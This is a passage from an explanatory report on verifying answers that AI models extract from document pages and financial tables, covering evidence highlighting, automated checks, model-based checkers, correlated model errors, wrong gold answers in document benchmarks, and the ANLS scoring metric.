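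Alternatively, a layout program can first divide the page into elements, such as paragraphs, headings, tables and pictures, so that the software locating the answer only has to choose among them. The resulting boxes have tidy edges, but they can't mark anything smaller than an element. If the layout program treats a table as one element, the highlight covers the whole table and the rater still has to find the cell.

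De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *DocAttriBench*, choose the element by covering each one in turn and measuring how much less likely the answer becomes. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer. For an answer of N tokens, the average log-probability is

L = (1 ÷ N) × [log P(token 1) + … + log P(token N)],

where each probability takes the page image and the preceding tokens into account. The score of an element is

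Δ = L(full page) − L(page with the element covered).

Suppose L is −0.2 for the full page. If covering the income statement lowers L to −1.1, it scores 0.9. If covering a paragraph about the company's history leaves L at −0.2, the paragraph scores zero. The software picks the highest-scoring element, but discards the example if that score is below 0.1 or too close to the second-highest.

Both ways of producing a region can use the same test of accuracy, which compares the predicted box with a recorded one:

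overlap = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one box covers.

The overlap score is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch. The usual pass mark is 0.5. Suppose the recorded box covers the revenue row and is 500 pixels wide and 20 tall, and the answer's box is the same size but 10 pixels too low. The two boxes share 5,000 of the 15,000 square pixels they cover together, so the score is 0.33 and the answer's box fails.

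A 60-pixel-tall box that covers the revenue row and the headings above it also scores 0.33 and fails, although a rater would find it more useful than the recorded box. If the recorded box covers the whole table, a prediction that leaves out the bottom fifth scores 0.8 and passes, even if that fifth contains note 1. The overlap score measures agreement with the recorded box, so it can't show whether a highlight contains what a rater needs.

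### How accurate automatic regions are

DocAttriBench has about 296,000 questions with recorded regions, drawn from existing datasets of documents, slides and web pages. De Grandis and colleagues tested 16 models on part of it, then trained three of them further to mark regions. These are some of their results on questions from *DocVQA*, whose pages are mostly old scans. The region score combines the share of predicted boxes that pass the overlap test with the share of recorded boxes the model found.

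| Model | Answer accuracy | Region score | Answer and region both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.7% | 14.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.9% | 41.8% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, further trained on DocAttriBench | 61.9% | 75.3% | 44.1% |

Qwen3-VL-32B, the best of the general-purpose models, answered nearly three-quarters of the questions correctly, but it both answered correctly and drew the right box around the evidence less than a third of the time. Even when it was given the correct answer and only had to mark the evidence, its average region score across all the sources was 46.8%.

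Further training made a smaller model much better at marking regions but somewhat worse at answering. Another model, InternVL3.5-8B, lost more answer accuracy, dropping from 70.3% to 51.4%, while its region score on the same pages rose from 22.0% to 69.8%. A developer could avoid this trade-off by using one model to answer and another to find the evidence.

The recorded regions contain errors too, because software chose them. To measure these errors, three annotators marked the evidence for 100 examples from each source. For the *DocVQA* examples that passed the filters, the software's box matched one of theirs 98.9% of the time. Some of the source datasets' answers had no support in the document, and counting those examples as errors lowers the figure to 88.0%. The equivalent figure for *LongDocURL*, a set of questions about long documents, is 74.6%.

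The filters also removed many of the cases a rater would find difficult. DocAttriBench leaves out questions whose evidence spans several boxes or pages, so readers can learn little from its scores about answers such as a growth rate based on two tables or a figure that depends on a distant note.

CiteVQA, a benchmark of 1,897 questions about 711 long PDFs, includes evidence from several places. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) used 719 of its questions to compare two ways of citing evidence. Six freely available models either wrote coordinates or copied out the words that supported their answer. For the copied words, a layout program divided the pages into elements, and a search program matched each quotation to the element it most resembled.

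| Range across six models | Coordinates | Quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary evidence found | 0.3–8.1% | 25.9–46.9% |
| Good answers without adequate evidence | 82.1–97.0% | 38.6–65.4% |

Quotations worked far better, although even the best model missed more than half of the evidence needed. Asking for quotations made little difference to answer quality for five of the six models. The sixth, Qwen3-VL-8B, lost about six points, mainly on questions that required calculation.

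When giving coordinates, a model often cited the right page but boxed the wrong part of it. Qwen3-VL-8B cited the right page for 30.7% of the necessary evidence, but its boxes reached an overlap of 0.1 for only 5.8%. A rating tool that used this model would do better to show the page number and leave out the box, since a misplaced box draws the rater's attention away from the evidence.

Some models give better coordinates. Liu and colleagues cite published results in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, a commercial model, found 68.9% of the necessary evidence using coordinates. The six models they tested themselves are small by current standards, with between 8 and 31 billion parameters. The documents they could obtain also tended to have usable text layers, so it is unclear how well either method works on collections of poor scans.

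The search program that matches quotations to elements always returns the closest element, even if the model invented the quotation. The rater then sees a box around a real paragraph on a similar subject. A tool could guard against this by showing no highlight when the match is weak. Charts are also hard to match because they may have no words to quote. In one example, a model described a chart instead of quoting its caption, and the search program highlighted a heading on the previous page.

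### Evidence that reproduces the answer

A region can be in roughly the right place but not contain enough to support the answer. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) tested for this with text documents. They asked models which sentences had led to an answer. They then gave a model only those sentences, asked the original question again, and compared the two answers.

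The answers agreed for 74% of the questions with GPT-4o, 65% with GPT-4o mini and 53% with Gemini 2 Flash. When the answers disagreed, a rater who relied on the selected sentences might reject a correct answer or have to go back to the full document. These are old models, and newer ones may select better sentences.

Their own system, BLIP, searches for a small set of sentences that reproduces the answer, and keeps removing sentences until removing any other would change the answer. This could save a lot of reading. The researchers work with journalists who extract officers' names from police records, and one of the files has 35 pages. A person could check a few sentences from such a file in under a minute.

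However, a model can also reproduce a wrong answer. If it mistakes the three-month revenue for the six-month figure, it may repeat the error when given only the table it misread. The evidence then passes the test because it contains whatever misled the model. The masking method in DocAttriBench has the same limitation, because it measures what the answer depends on, whether or not the answer is right.

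Removing every unnecessary sentence can remove the one that would expose an error. Suppose a model outputs that the invented company lost $412 thousand in the quarter after all charges. The model didn't use note 1, so it gives the same answer with or without it. BLIP would therefore drop the note as unnecessary, and the rater would see evidence that agrees with the answer without seeing the note that contradicts it.

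### Wrong and narrow highlights

A misplaced highlight is more dangerous when it marks something that looks right. Suppose the rater is checking a claim about this year's revenue. If the highlight is on a paragraph about office leases, the rater will notice, lose a few seconds and start searching. But if it's on last year's revenue row, the label fits and the numbers look plausible, so the rater may reject a true claim because the digits differ, or accept a false one because the model took its number from that row.

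An incomplete highlight is harder to notice than a misplaced one. On PageGuide's dense pages, the model found 60% of the evidence that annotators had marked, and 70% of what it cited was correct. Each question needed two pieces of evidence, so if the model found each piece 60% of the time, independently, it would find both for only 36% of the questions. A rater who checks only the highlights will often see just half of the evidence.

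A box around a single table cell, such as (412), leaves out the row label, column heading, scale and note, which the rater needs to catch the scale, sign, column and footnote errors described earlier. A box around the whole table includes these but doesn't show which cell the model used. A better display would highlight the cell strongly and those four items more faintly, with the rest of the page still visible. When the headings are on an earlier page, the tool could repeat them above the table, as spreadsheet programs do when someone scrolls down.

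To highlight the scale and the note even when the model did not use them, software must follow the structure of the table rather than rely on the evidence the model cites. Merged headings and faint lines can cause the software to misread that structure, so the tool should let the rater turn the highlights off and see the original scan.

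## What software can check, and what it leaves to people

Software can run the same check on every claim with little effort, but each check tests only part of what makes a claim true. The six checks below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

They can be compared on six false claims about the invented table. Four misuse the operating row, as before: a loss of $412 million in the quarter (wrong scale), a profit of $412 thousand (wrong sign), a loss of $731 thousand (wrong column), and a loss of $412 thousand after all charges (footnote ignored). Two are about revenue: $9,810 thousand for the six months (a misread digit), and growth of 2.6% in the quarter (calculated from the six-month columns). For each claim, the answer quotes the correct row of the table as support.

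### Quotations, numbers and totals

**Exact quotation matching** searches the page's text for the quotation. It catches invented quotations and altered words, such as "may" for "shall". All six false claims pass because the rows they quote are genuine. On a scan, the check also rejects some accurate quotations because the OCR text may contain misread characters.

The software looks for the claimed number in the quoted row. This catches the misread digit, because the claim says 9,810 and the revenue row contains 9,310. The four claims about the operating row pass. Neither the false 2.6% nor the correct 5.2% appears in the revenue row, so the software has to skip computed figures or it will reject them all.

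In Nandula's test on company filings, most of the wrong answers that passed both checks had the wrong scale or came from the wrong column. Nandula suggests a stronger check that also requires the model to quote the column heading and the stated units. The software would still have to work out whether the heading applies to the number in the answer.

**Totals.** Software can check that revenue minus costs equals operating income. Suppose the full income statement also gives operating costs of 5,232 for the quarter and 10,041 for the six months. A quarterly profit of 412 fails the check because 4,820 − 5,232 is −412. Six-month revenue of 9,810 also fails because 9,810 − 10,041 is −231, not −731. The scale error passes because the subtraction works in both thousands and millions. The column error fails if the revenue and costs come from the three-month column, but passes if the model took all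 three figures from the six-month column.

A total may not add up even when every figure has been read correctly. The sum of ten rounded figures can differ from their rounded total by as much as 5 in the last digit. Blank cells cause more trouble. Companies that file with the SEC declare in a separate file which lines add up to which totals, and *Reclassified to Conform* (2026) tested 104,408 of these sums in the annual reports of 200 companies. When every part had a number, 98.7% of the totals added up. But in 9.2% of all the tests, the total didn't add up because one of its parts had no number for that period, and software that counted those blanks as zero would raise false alarms.

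### Tags and recomputation

**Machine-readable tags.** Comparing a claim with the right XBRL tag in the company's filing catches the digit, scale, sign and column errors. It misses the footnote error if the company tagged the row simply as operating income, because the value under that tag is also −412,000. Companies also make tagging mistakes, and most scanned documents have no tags.

Recomputing the answer with the model's own formula would only reproduce the false growth figure of 2.6%. To catch that error, software has to work out from the question which formula and cells to use, instead of taking them from the answer.

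*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) combines tags with this kind of recomputation. A language model first identifies the items, periods and units the question requires. The software then takes the values from the company's tags. It accepts a formula only from the question, the sums declared in the filing, a list of standard financial definitions or the filing's text. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of equations can all hold at once, then compares the result with the answer. The tolerance is half a unit in the last reported digit, or 0.05 percentage points for a percentage with one decimal. VeriFin accepts the answer, rejects it, or abstains if it can't establish a value or the formula.

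On 600 questions about company accounts, a language model acting as judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones from Qwen3-30B, while VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones. The test favours VeriFin because Hall and colleagues built the questions from the sums that companies declare, which are one of VeriFin's sources of formulas.

**A second model** can read the headings and notes as well as the digits, so it could catch any of the six errors, but it could also miss any of them. The table shows which errors each check catches. A dash means the check doesn't apply.

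| Check | Digit | Scale | Sign | Column | Footnote | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation is on the page | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Number is in the quotation | Yes | No | No | No | No | – |
| Totals add up | Yes | No | Yes | Sometimes | No | – |
| Claim agrees with the tag | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Recomputation from the question | – | – | – | – | Only if the formula includes the charge | Yes |
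| Second model | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

### Rules that aren't printed on the page

Sometimes the meaning of a figure depends on rules that don't appear beside it. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, wrote software to check such cases and used it on answers to 540 questions about SEC filings. One question was how many shares an investment group held in the games company Take-Two Interactive. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number is in the filing, but it is one member firm's holding. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

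The software checks whether a number's digits and arithmetic match the source, and separately checks its meaning, which is whether it belongs to the right company or group, item, period and unit. For the three models tested, 95% to 99% of claims passed the check on digits and arithmetic. Of the claims that failed any check, 68% to 82% passed the digits and arithmetic check but failed on meaning. Zhu and colleagues count correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs as an error of meaning, and without those cases the range falls to 54% to 72%.

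Software that checks meaning is hard to get right. Zhu and colleagues found 18 types of fault in theirs while debugging it on answers from Claude Opus 5.5. Fixing these faults raised the share of Claude's claims that passed the check on meaning from 70.8% to 93.8%, although the answers hadn't changed. A financial analyst then reviewed a sample of claims from all three models. The results suggest that about 20% of the finished software's "fail" verdicts on meaning are wrong, as are about 5% of its "pass" verdicts. The software did much worse on group holdings, where 11 of the 14 sampled claims it had passed were wrong.

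### Models as checkers

Researchers have also tested models as checkers of extracted data. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, planted 39 errors in data that a person had extracted from ten documents on planning policy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found two of the errors when asked to compare the data carefully with the documents.

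| Planted error | Number planted | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong publication year | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong type of policy objective | 7 | 0 |
| Contents of two columns swapped | 8 | 0 |
| Contents of rows swapped between documents | 10 | 0 |
| Unrelated sentence inserted | 4 | 1 |

The model's feedback listed the swapped cells as correct and included page numbers for them, so a page number from a model checker doesn't show that the entry matches the page.

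The model also suggested many unnecessary changes. When Stewart-Evans and colleagues gave it the original data, in which a second person had found no significant errors, only 12 of its 53 proposed changes were potentially useful. The trial took place in late 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers also gave it five documents at once and a long list of items to check, so it might have done better checking one item against one page at a time.

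A more recent study measured how often models misuse a table that they have in front of them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, call these mistakes data-referencing errors and define two types:

- an incorrect citation, where a value doesn't match the table, comes from the wrong row or column, or doesn't exist;
- an omission, where the response leaves out part of what it needs, such as one row from a list of all the rows.

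When nine models answered questions about Wikipedia tables, the share of responses that omitted or miscited data at least once, not counting arithmetic slips, ranged from 5.7% for gpt-oss-20b to 46.5% for Llama 4 Scout. Qwen3-8B's rate was 14.0%, and it fell only to 12.5% when the prompt included an instruction not to omit or miscite anything. On questions about earnings reports, the same model's rate was 33.6%. These models are small or no longer current, but they received the tables as clean text, and scans would add reading errors.

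Scoring only the final answer misses many of these errors. Of Qwen3-8B's faulty responses about the Wikipedia tables, 47% still reached the right answer.

To find the errors, Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as a judge, and found that the response could mislead the judge. In one example, the table lists seven gold medals and three silver for the Soviet Union, but the response gives the number of silver medals as seven. The judge approved this response, but when it also received the correct answer, it identified that the seven came from the gold column. With the correct answers supplied, people agreed with about 93% of its judgements in a sample of 100, but a rater checking a new document doesn't have the correct answer.

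They also trained a small model as a critic that works without the correct answer. It scored 78.2% on F1, which combines two shares:

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R),

where P is the share of flagged passages that contain an error and R is the share of faulty passages that the critic flags. The score sounds better than it is. Half of the test passages contained an error, so a critic that flagged every passage would have P = 0.5 and R = 1, and would score 66.7%. The same model scored 69.5% before training.

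When errors are rarer, most of the critic's flags would be false alarms. An F1 of 78% is consistent with a critic that misses 22% of faulty passages and flags 22% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 passages were faulty, that critic would flag 78 of them, along with 198 sound passages. It can still be useful if a flag only makes the model try again. Retrying cut Qwen3-8B's error rate on the Wikipedia tables from 14.0% to 10.1%.

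The order of the rows can also affect what a model checker finds. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, asked three models to list the rows relevant to a question that had faulty data, such as missing values or outliers. The models found all of these rows in 44% to 61% of cases when the rows were near the top of the table, and in 59% to 73% when the same rows were near the bottom. They also found fewer when the faulty rows were far apart. Looking for bad data is different from checking an answer, but rerunning a model checker with the rows shuffled would be a simple precaution.

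### A second reading with a narrower question

A second model can also read the page for itself instead of judging an answer, much as a person does in independent re-extraction. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DoubleTake*, tested a version of this on 4,816 questions about documents, using page images. Their system works in five steps:

1. A model reads up to five pages, answers the question and, in a separate call, records the evidence.
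2. That record guides a search for more pages, and the model reads and answers again.
3. A planner compares the two answers and their evidence, and writes one factual question that would help settle the matter.
4. A verifier answers that question from the page images without seeing either answer or the recorded evidence.
5. A final call combines everything into one answer.

In one case, one reading gave 10% as the share of learning that traditional tests can assess, and the other gave 90%. The planner generated a question about what each percentage measured, and the verifier correctly identified 10% as the share that tests can assess.

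| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 60.1% |
| Two readings, no further check | 64.6% |
| Two readings, then rereading with the original question | 66.0% |
| Two readings, then a focused question | 66.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the extra reading. The focused question added 0.8 percentage points over a general rereading, or about 38 questions, although it did better on all four benchmarks.

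The final answer was right 95.8% of the time when the first two readings were both right, 66.2% when only one was, and 13.2% when both were wrong. The same model, Qwen3-VL-8B, played every role, so the verifier may well have misread the page in the same way as the readers.

More reading also made the system worse at recognising when a document has no answer. On questions where one of the benchmarks lists no evidence, accuracy was 81.1% with one direct answer and 70.4% with DoubleTake. A second reading of this kind is therefore a poor way to check claims that a document doesn't contain something.

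### When two readings share a mistake

A second reading is most likely to repeat the first one's mistake when the same model does both. Yang and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-8B counted the first places in a table of 20 rows. It left out one row and got 16 instead of 17. It then recounted several times, even changing how it numbered the rows, but left out the same row each time.

Different models can share mistakes too. In tests with three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong would choose the same option a third of the time by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models. Replacing a weak second model with a strong one may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the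 remaining ones harder to detect.

How often two models make the same mistake depends on which models are paired. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of models on difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time in one pair and 2.1% in another.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

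All three studies used multiple-choice questions, which have only a few possible wrong answers. A number taken from a table could be wrong in many more ways, but some wrong numbers are much more likely than others, such as the six-month figure two columns away from the three-month one.

### Dividing the work

Software can safely reject a claim only if it can disprove it; failing to confirm it isn't enough. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) describes software that marks a claim "refuted" only if the contradicting evidence concerns the same company, period, measure, scope and unit. If the available evidence can't settle the claim, the software marks it "unverified" and doesn't count it as an error. For example, finding six-month revenue of 9,310 doesn't refute a claim that three-month revenue was 4,820.

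On that principle, software could reject a claim without human help if:

- a reliable tag for the same item, period and unit has a different value;
- the calculation gives a different result with inputs and a formula that someone has already confirmed;
- a quotation is missing from a text layer that came from the original file, not from OCR.

If a quotation is missing from the OCR text or a total doesn't add up, a person should look at the page. A person should also check any claim that says something is absent, depends on headings, notes or definitions for its meaning, or can't be tested automatically.

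DoubleTake's planner suggests a way to put these claims to a rater. The tool could display the question "What does operating income exclude in the three months to June 2025?" instead of "Is this answer right?" The rater then has to read note 1, and the question doesn't reveal the model's answer.

### Sending only disagreements to people

It is cheaper to have two models read every document and send people only the claims on which the models disagree. But then nobody sees the errors on which the models agree. Suppose at least one of the two models is wrong on 150 of 1,000 claims. If they shared mistakes as often as the most similar pair in the science test, about 70 wrong answers would go through unseen. If they shared mistakes as often as the least similar pair, about three would.

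The project can't tell which of these is closer to the truth by looking at the disagreements. It can find out by having people check a random sample of the claims on which the models agree. If a share p of those claims is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no errors is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

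The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

| Sample with no errors | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If the models agree on 900 claims and people find no errors in a random 150 of them, the error rate could still be as high as 2%, or about 18 of the 900 claims. If people find one error, the rate could be as high as about 3.1% (4.7 divided by the number of claims checked). Likewise, VeriFin's 304 accepted answers contained no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 1% on similar questions.

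The formula holds only if the auditor notices every error in the sample. If the auditor catches only a share d of them, the bound becomes about 3 ÷ (d × n). In the experiment with emissions tables, people who could see the suggested value caught about 77% of the values taken from the wrong cell. At that rate, a clean sample of 150 gives a bound of 2.6% instead of 2%. Because the sample is small, auditors can extract the values again without seeing the models' answer.

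The sample also has to cover many documents, because errors cluster, as they did in the old vehicle registration tables. Finding 300 correct cells in three tables would be weak evidence that the other tables are correct.

The overall bound can also be low even when the error rate among difficult claims is high. If only 10 of the 150 sampled claims depend on a footnote, and all 10 are right, the upper bound on the error rate for those claims is 26%. To lower it to 3%, the auditors would have to check about 100 claims with footnotes and find no errors.

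## Wrong and ambiguous gold answers in document datasets

Most gold answers come from people reading the same kinds of pages that mislead raters, so some of these answers are wrong. If the gold answer is wrong, a model that reads the page correctly is marked wrong, and a rater who trusts the gold answer rejects a true claim.

### How people make gold answers

Mathew and colleagues built *DocVQA*, with its 50,000 questions about document pages, in three stages:

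1. A worker looks at a page and writes up to ten questions, copying each answer word for word from the page. The worker can give more than one answer to a question.
2. A second worker sees the page and the questions, but not the answers, and answers the questions. This worker can also flag a question as unclear, which removes it from the dataset.
3. If none of the first worker's answers exactly matches any of the second worker's, the question goes to the authors, who edit it or drop it.

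The second stage is a form of independent re-extraction, so it catches most slips that only one worker makes. But a mistake survives if both workers make it, because a match ends the process. Suppose the dataset contained the invented half-year table and asked for operating income in the three months of 2025. If both workers copied 412 without the brackets, the gold answer would be a profit instead of a loss, and the authors would never see it.

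Two workers can also agree because they share an assumption. In a dataset that allows calculation, "How much did three-month revenue grow?" has two good answers, $240,000 and 5.2%. If both workers assume the question asks for a dollar amount, they both write $240,000, and nobody notices that the question is ambiguous.

The authors can't tell how often two workers share a mistake or an assumption, because the third stage shows them only the mismatches.

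Extra answers can also introduce mistakes. A single match is enough to skip the review, so a wrong alternative could stay in the dataset beside a right answer. *InfographicVQA* keeps both workers' answers when they differ, so a mistake by either worker becomes an accepted answer.

Some newer datasets rely on reviewers instead. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes 15,000 questions about long PDFs, all written by trained annotators. Reviewers checked every question once and a sample twice, and sent faulty ones back. Sourati and colleagues don't treat the acceptance scores as a measure of accuracy, partly because the scores come from a larger collection. Reviewers are also more likely to make a mistake when they confirm a finished answer than when they extract the value again.

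The first draft of a dataset can contain many errors. *FinMMDocR* (2025), a set of financial questions, started with 759 candidates, discarded 159 and revised 494 of the remaining 600. The revisions corrected the record of where the numbers came from in 451 cases, the calculation in 80 and the wording of the question in 36. These errors never reached the published dataset, but a project with less time for review would have released many of them.

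### The corrections to MMLongBench-Doc

*MMLongBench-Doc* has 1,082 questions about 135 long PDFs. For *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, Zhang changed the annotations of 106 questions (9.8%). Zhang changed the gold answer for 64 questions, the wording for 38, the list of evidence pages for 27 and the expected format for 19. Some questions had more than one of these changes.

| Fault | Number | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
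| Wrong answer | 26 | The question is sound, but the document gives a different answer |
| Faulty question | 19 | It has the wrong page or year, a typo, a false premise or a similar defect |
| Ambiguous question | 19 | Two readings are defensible, and the gold answer fits only one |
| Incomplete answer | 16 | The gold answer leaves out some items, or an equally correct form |
| Answerable after all | 14 | The gold answer is "not answerable", but the document gives an answer |
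| Wrong document | 10 | The dataset contains a different PDF under the document's file name |
| Not answerable after all | 2 | The document doesn't support the gold answer |

Only the 26 in the first row are wrong answers to valid questions. Zhang removed the ten questions about the wrong document because no system could answer them. Another question appeared twice, once with the answer 46% and once with "not answerable". The document gives 46% on page 97, so Zhang deleted the "not answerable" copy. These removals left 1,071 questions.

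Five mistakes kept recurring, and raters could make all of them:

- counting a table cell that wraps onto a second line as two entries, which gave 17 items in a troubleshooting table that lists 15;
- multiplying a survey percentage by the wrong base, such as applying a share of internet users to everyone who replied;
- reading a chart one gridline away from the printed label;
- copying a value from the row above or below, which Zhang considers the hardest mistake to spot because the result looks plausible;
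- confusing categories, as in a question about the packaging company Amcor in 2020, where the document was Best Buy's annual report and the gold answer was Best Buy's own figure for 2023.

Some gold answers also had the wrong sign. One question asks for the percentage change in Amazon's allowance for returns from 2016 to 2017. The allowance fell from 156 to 62, so the change is (62 − 156) ÷ 156 = −60.3%, but the gold answer was 60.3%.

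Other faults come from conventions the annotator never wrote down. One question asks for a company's "total debt", but the filing lists short-term borrowings, long-term debt due within the year, other long-term debt and lease liabilities separately. The right total depends on which of these the reader includes.

The dataset is also inconsistent about things that aren't there. Of the 287 questions that begin "how many", 14 had the gold answer 0 because the thing was absent, while 56 had "not answerable", including some of almost the same form. For one brochure, the gold answer for the number of dogs and cats on page 17 was 0, but for the number of people wearing sunglasses on page 5 it was "not answerable". A system therefore loses marks on some of these questions whether it always answers "none" or always declines. As a result of Zhang's test for an empty set, 14 gold answers now accept "none"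 or 0 as well as "not answerable".

Zhang started from questions that one system had answered confidently and the original scoring had marked wrong, so the 9.8% is not an error rate for the dataset. Faults are common among such questions, which makes this an efficient way to find them, but it tends to miss wrong gold answers when the system made the same mistake as the annotator. Zhang did not check a random sample and says the overall error rate remains unmeasured. The audit was also incomplete for questions that ask for a count or a list. In about 95 of those, a capable system disagreed with the gold answer, but Zhang could not prove the gold answer wrong.

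Zhang works for PageIndex, a company with a document product, and corrections found this way tend to raise the scores of systems like the one that prompted them. Readers can check most of the changes because Zhang published the reasons for all but 13.

### Measured error rates in other datasets

Measuring the error rate of gold answers requires choosing questions without first looking at which ones a model got wrong. *FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this for the financial datasets *FinQA* and *TAT-QA*. Its annotators examined every test question in versions of these datasets that store each solution as a short program. They did the same for *FinCode*, a small set of finance problems, and for part of *FinanceMath*.

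| Dataset | Questions examined | Answers corrected | Questions clarified |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FinQA*, program version | 795 | 55 (6.9%) | 58 (7.3%) |
| *TAT-QA*, program version | 288 | 19 (6.6%) | 9 (3.1%) |
| *FinCode* | 47 | 6 (12.8%) | 1 (2.1%) |
| *FinanceMath* | 200 | 15 (7.5%) | 45 (22.5%) |

About 7% of the gold answers in the three larger sets needed correcting. Other researchers may have introduced some errors in the first two when they turned the original answers into programs, so the rates may not apply exactly to the original datasets. Many of the unclear questions didn't specify the form of the answer. For example, "the range of" some values could mean 70.18 to 81.05 or the difference of 10.87.

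*VL-DocIR* (2026), a dataset for testing how well software finds pages, reports an audit of 800 of its entries that found faults in 54 (6.75%). In 37 of these, the list of evidence pages was incorrect or included an unnecessary page. Faults were more common in questions with evidence in several documents (23 of 200 entries). The auditors sampled a fixed number of entries from each kind of question, so the rate for the whole dataset may differ.

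Evidence regions marked by software can be less reliable. De Grandis and colleagues report errors in 33% of the samples inspected from Paper-VISA, an earlier dataset with regions marked this way.

### Evidence that doesn't give a rate

*Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) describes a review of 100 *FinQA* questions that a model got wrong. The reviewers attributed 7% of these failures to a wrong, incomplete or ambiguous question or gold answer. If the model failed on 30% of the dataset, that would be about 2% of all questions. Classifying the failures also required judgement. In one case, the model gave a signed difference and the gold answer was the absolute difference. The reviewers counted this as the model's error because the model had ignored a convention of the field, but someone else might have called the question ambiguous.

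The available figures for *DocVQA* come from LandingAI, a software company. Its *DocVQA Challenge* reviews the 63 validation questions that its own system failed, and attributes 45 failures to the system and 18 to the dataset. LandingAI excluded the 18 from its score, which gave 5,286 ÷ 5,331 = 99.16%. Counting them as failures would have given 5,286 ÷ 5,349 = 98.82%. The 18 don't give an error rate for *DocVQA*, because LandingAI did not look for faults in the thousands of gold answers that its system matched.

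*ChartQA* and *InfographicVQA* seem to have had no comparable audit. In *ChartREG++*, Niu, Han and colleagues (2026) corrected some misplaced markers in a dataset derived from *ChartQA*, but they don't report how many. The markers show where the evidence is, so the corrections tell us little about whether the answers are correct.

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) gives examples of how annotators go wrong with company reports. Two annotators independently answered 46 questions. The team settled their disagreements by rereading the reports, and corrected the gold answers that turned out to be wrong. Annotators can easily mistake a single division's figure for the whole company's, particularly when the table is in a subsection about that division. A question about a company's "key financials" was also a problem, because there is no agreed list of them.

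### How wrong gold answers change a model's score

Let e be the share of gold answers that are wrong. Let a be the model's accuracy on the questions with right gold answers, and let m be the share of wrong gold answers that the model reproduces. Its score is

a(1 − e) + m × e.

When 7% of gold answers are wrong, a model that reads every page correctly scores 93%. Wrong gold answers can also change how models rank. Suppose one model is 95% accurate and never reproduces a wrong gold answer, while another is 90% accurate and reproduces 80% of them. The first scores 88.4% and the second 89.3%. A model could reproduce wrong gold answers by making the same reading mistakes as the annotators, or by learning their conventions from the dataset's training questions.

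Tang and colleagues tested two DeepSeek models on the original and the corrected questions. On the program version of *FinQA*, DeepSeek-V3 originally scored 61.8% and the newer DeepSeek-R1 scored 60.9%. On the corrected questions, V3 scored 85.4% and R1 scored 87.4%. The change in ranking could be due to chance, because the models differed by about 7 questions before the corrections and 16 after. On *FinanceMath*, R1's lead grew from 12.5 to 24 percentage points after the corrections.

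The corrections can't explain the whole rise on *FinQA*. Tang and colleagues changed 14% of its questions, which could add at most 14 points, but the scores rose by 24 and 27. They also made the scoring stricter, which should have lowered the scores. The rest of the gain most likely came from the new version specifying the units, signs, percentage format and number of decimals for the answer. Before that, models had probably been losing marks for correct results in an unexpected format.

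### Edit distance and ANLS

*DocVQA* and several later datasets use a score called average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS). For each question, software counts the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the model's answer into the gold answer. If that number is d and the longer of the two answers has L characters, then

score = 1 − d ÷ L, or 0 if d ÷ L is 0.5 or more.

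If a question has several gold answers, the best match counts. ANLS is the average over all questions.

Mathew and colleagues chose ANLS because OCR programs make small mistakes, and an exact comparison gives no credit for an answer with one wrong letter. People make such mistakes too. In one of the paper's examples, the gold answer is "dr. william j. darby" and the volunteer spelled the surname "darry". One of the 20 characters is wrong, so the answer scores 0.95. Partial credit like this is why the volunteers' ANLS was 0.981 although only 94.36% of their answers matched exactly. The answers that didn't match must have scored about 0.66 on average.

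Partial credit makes sense for a misspelled name but not for a number. If the gold answer is "412.5", the answer "41.25" is ten times too small, but it scores 1 − 2 ÷ 5 = 0.6 because only two of its five characters need replacing. If the gold answer is "−60.3%", the answer "60.3%" turns a fall into a rise but scores 0.83 because it lacks only one of six characters. "60.3% decrease" is correct but scores 0, because matching it to the gold answer takes ten changes and the longer string has 14 characters.

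### The 5% rule for charts

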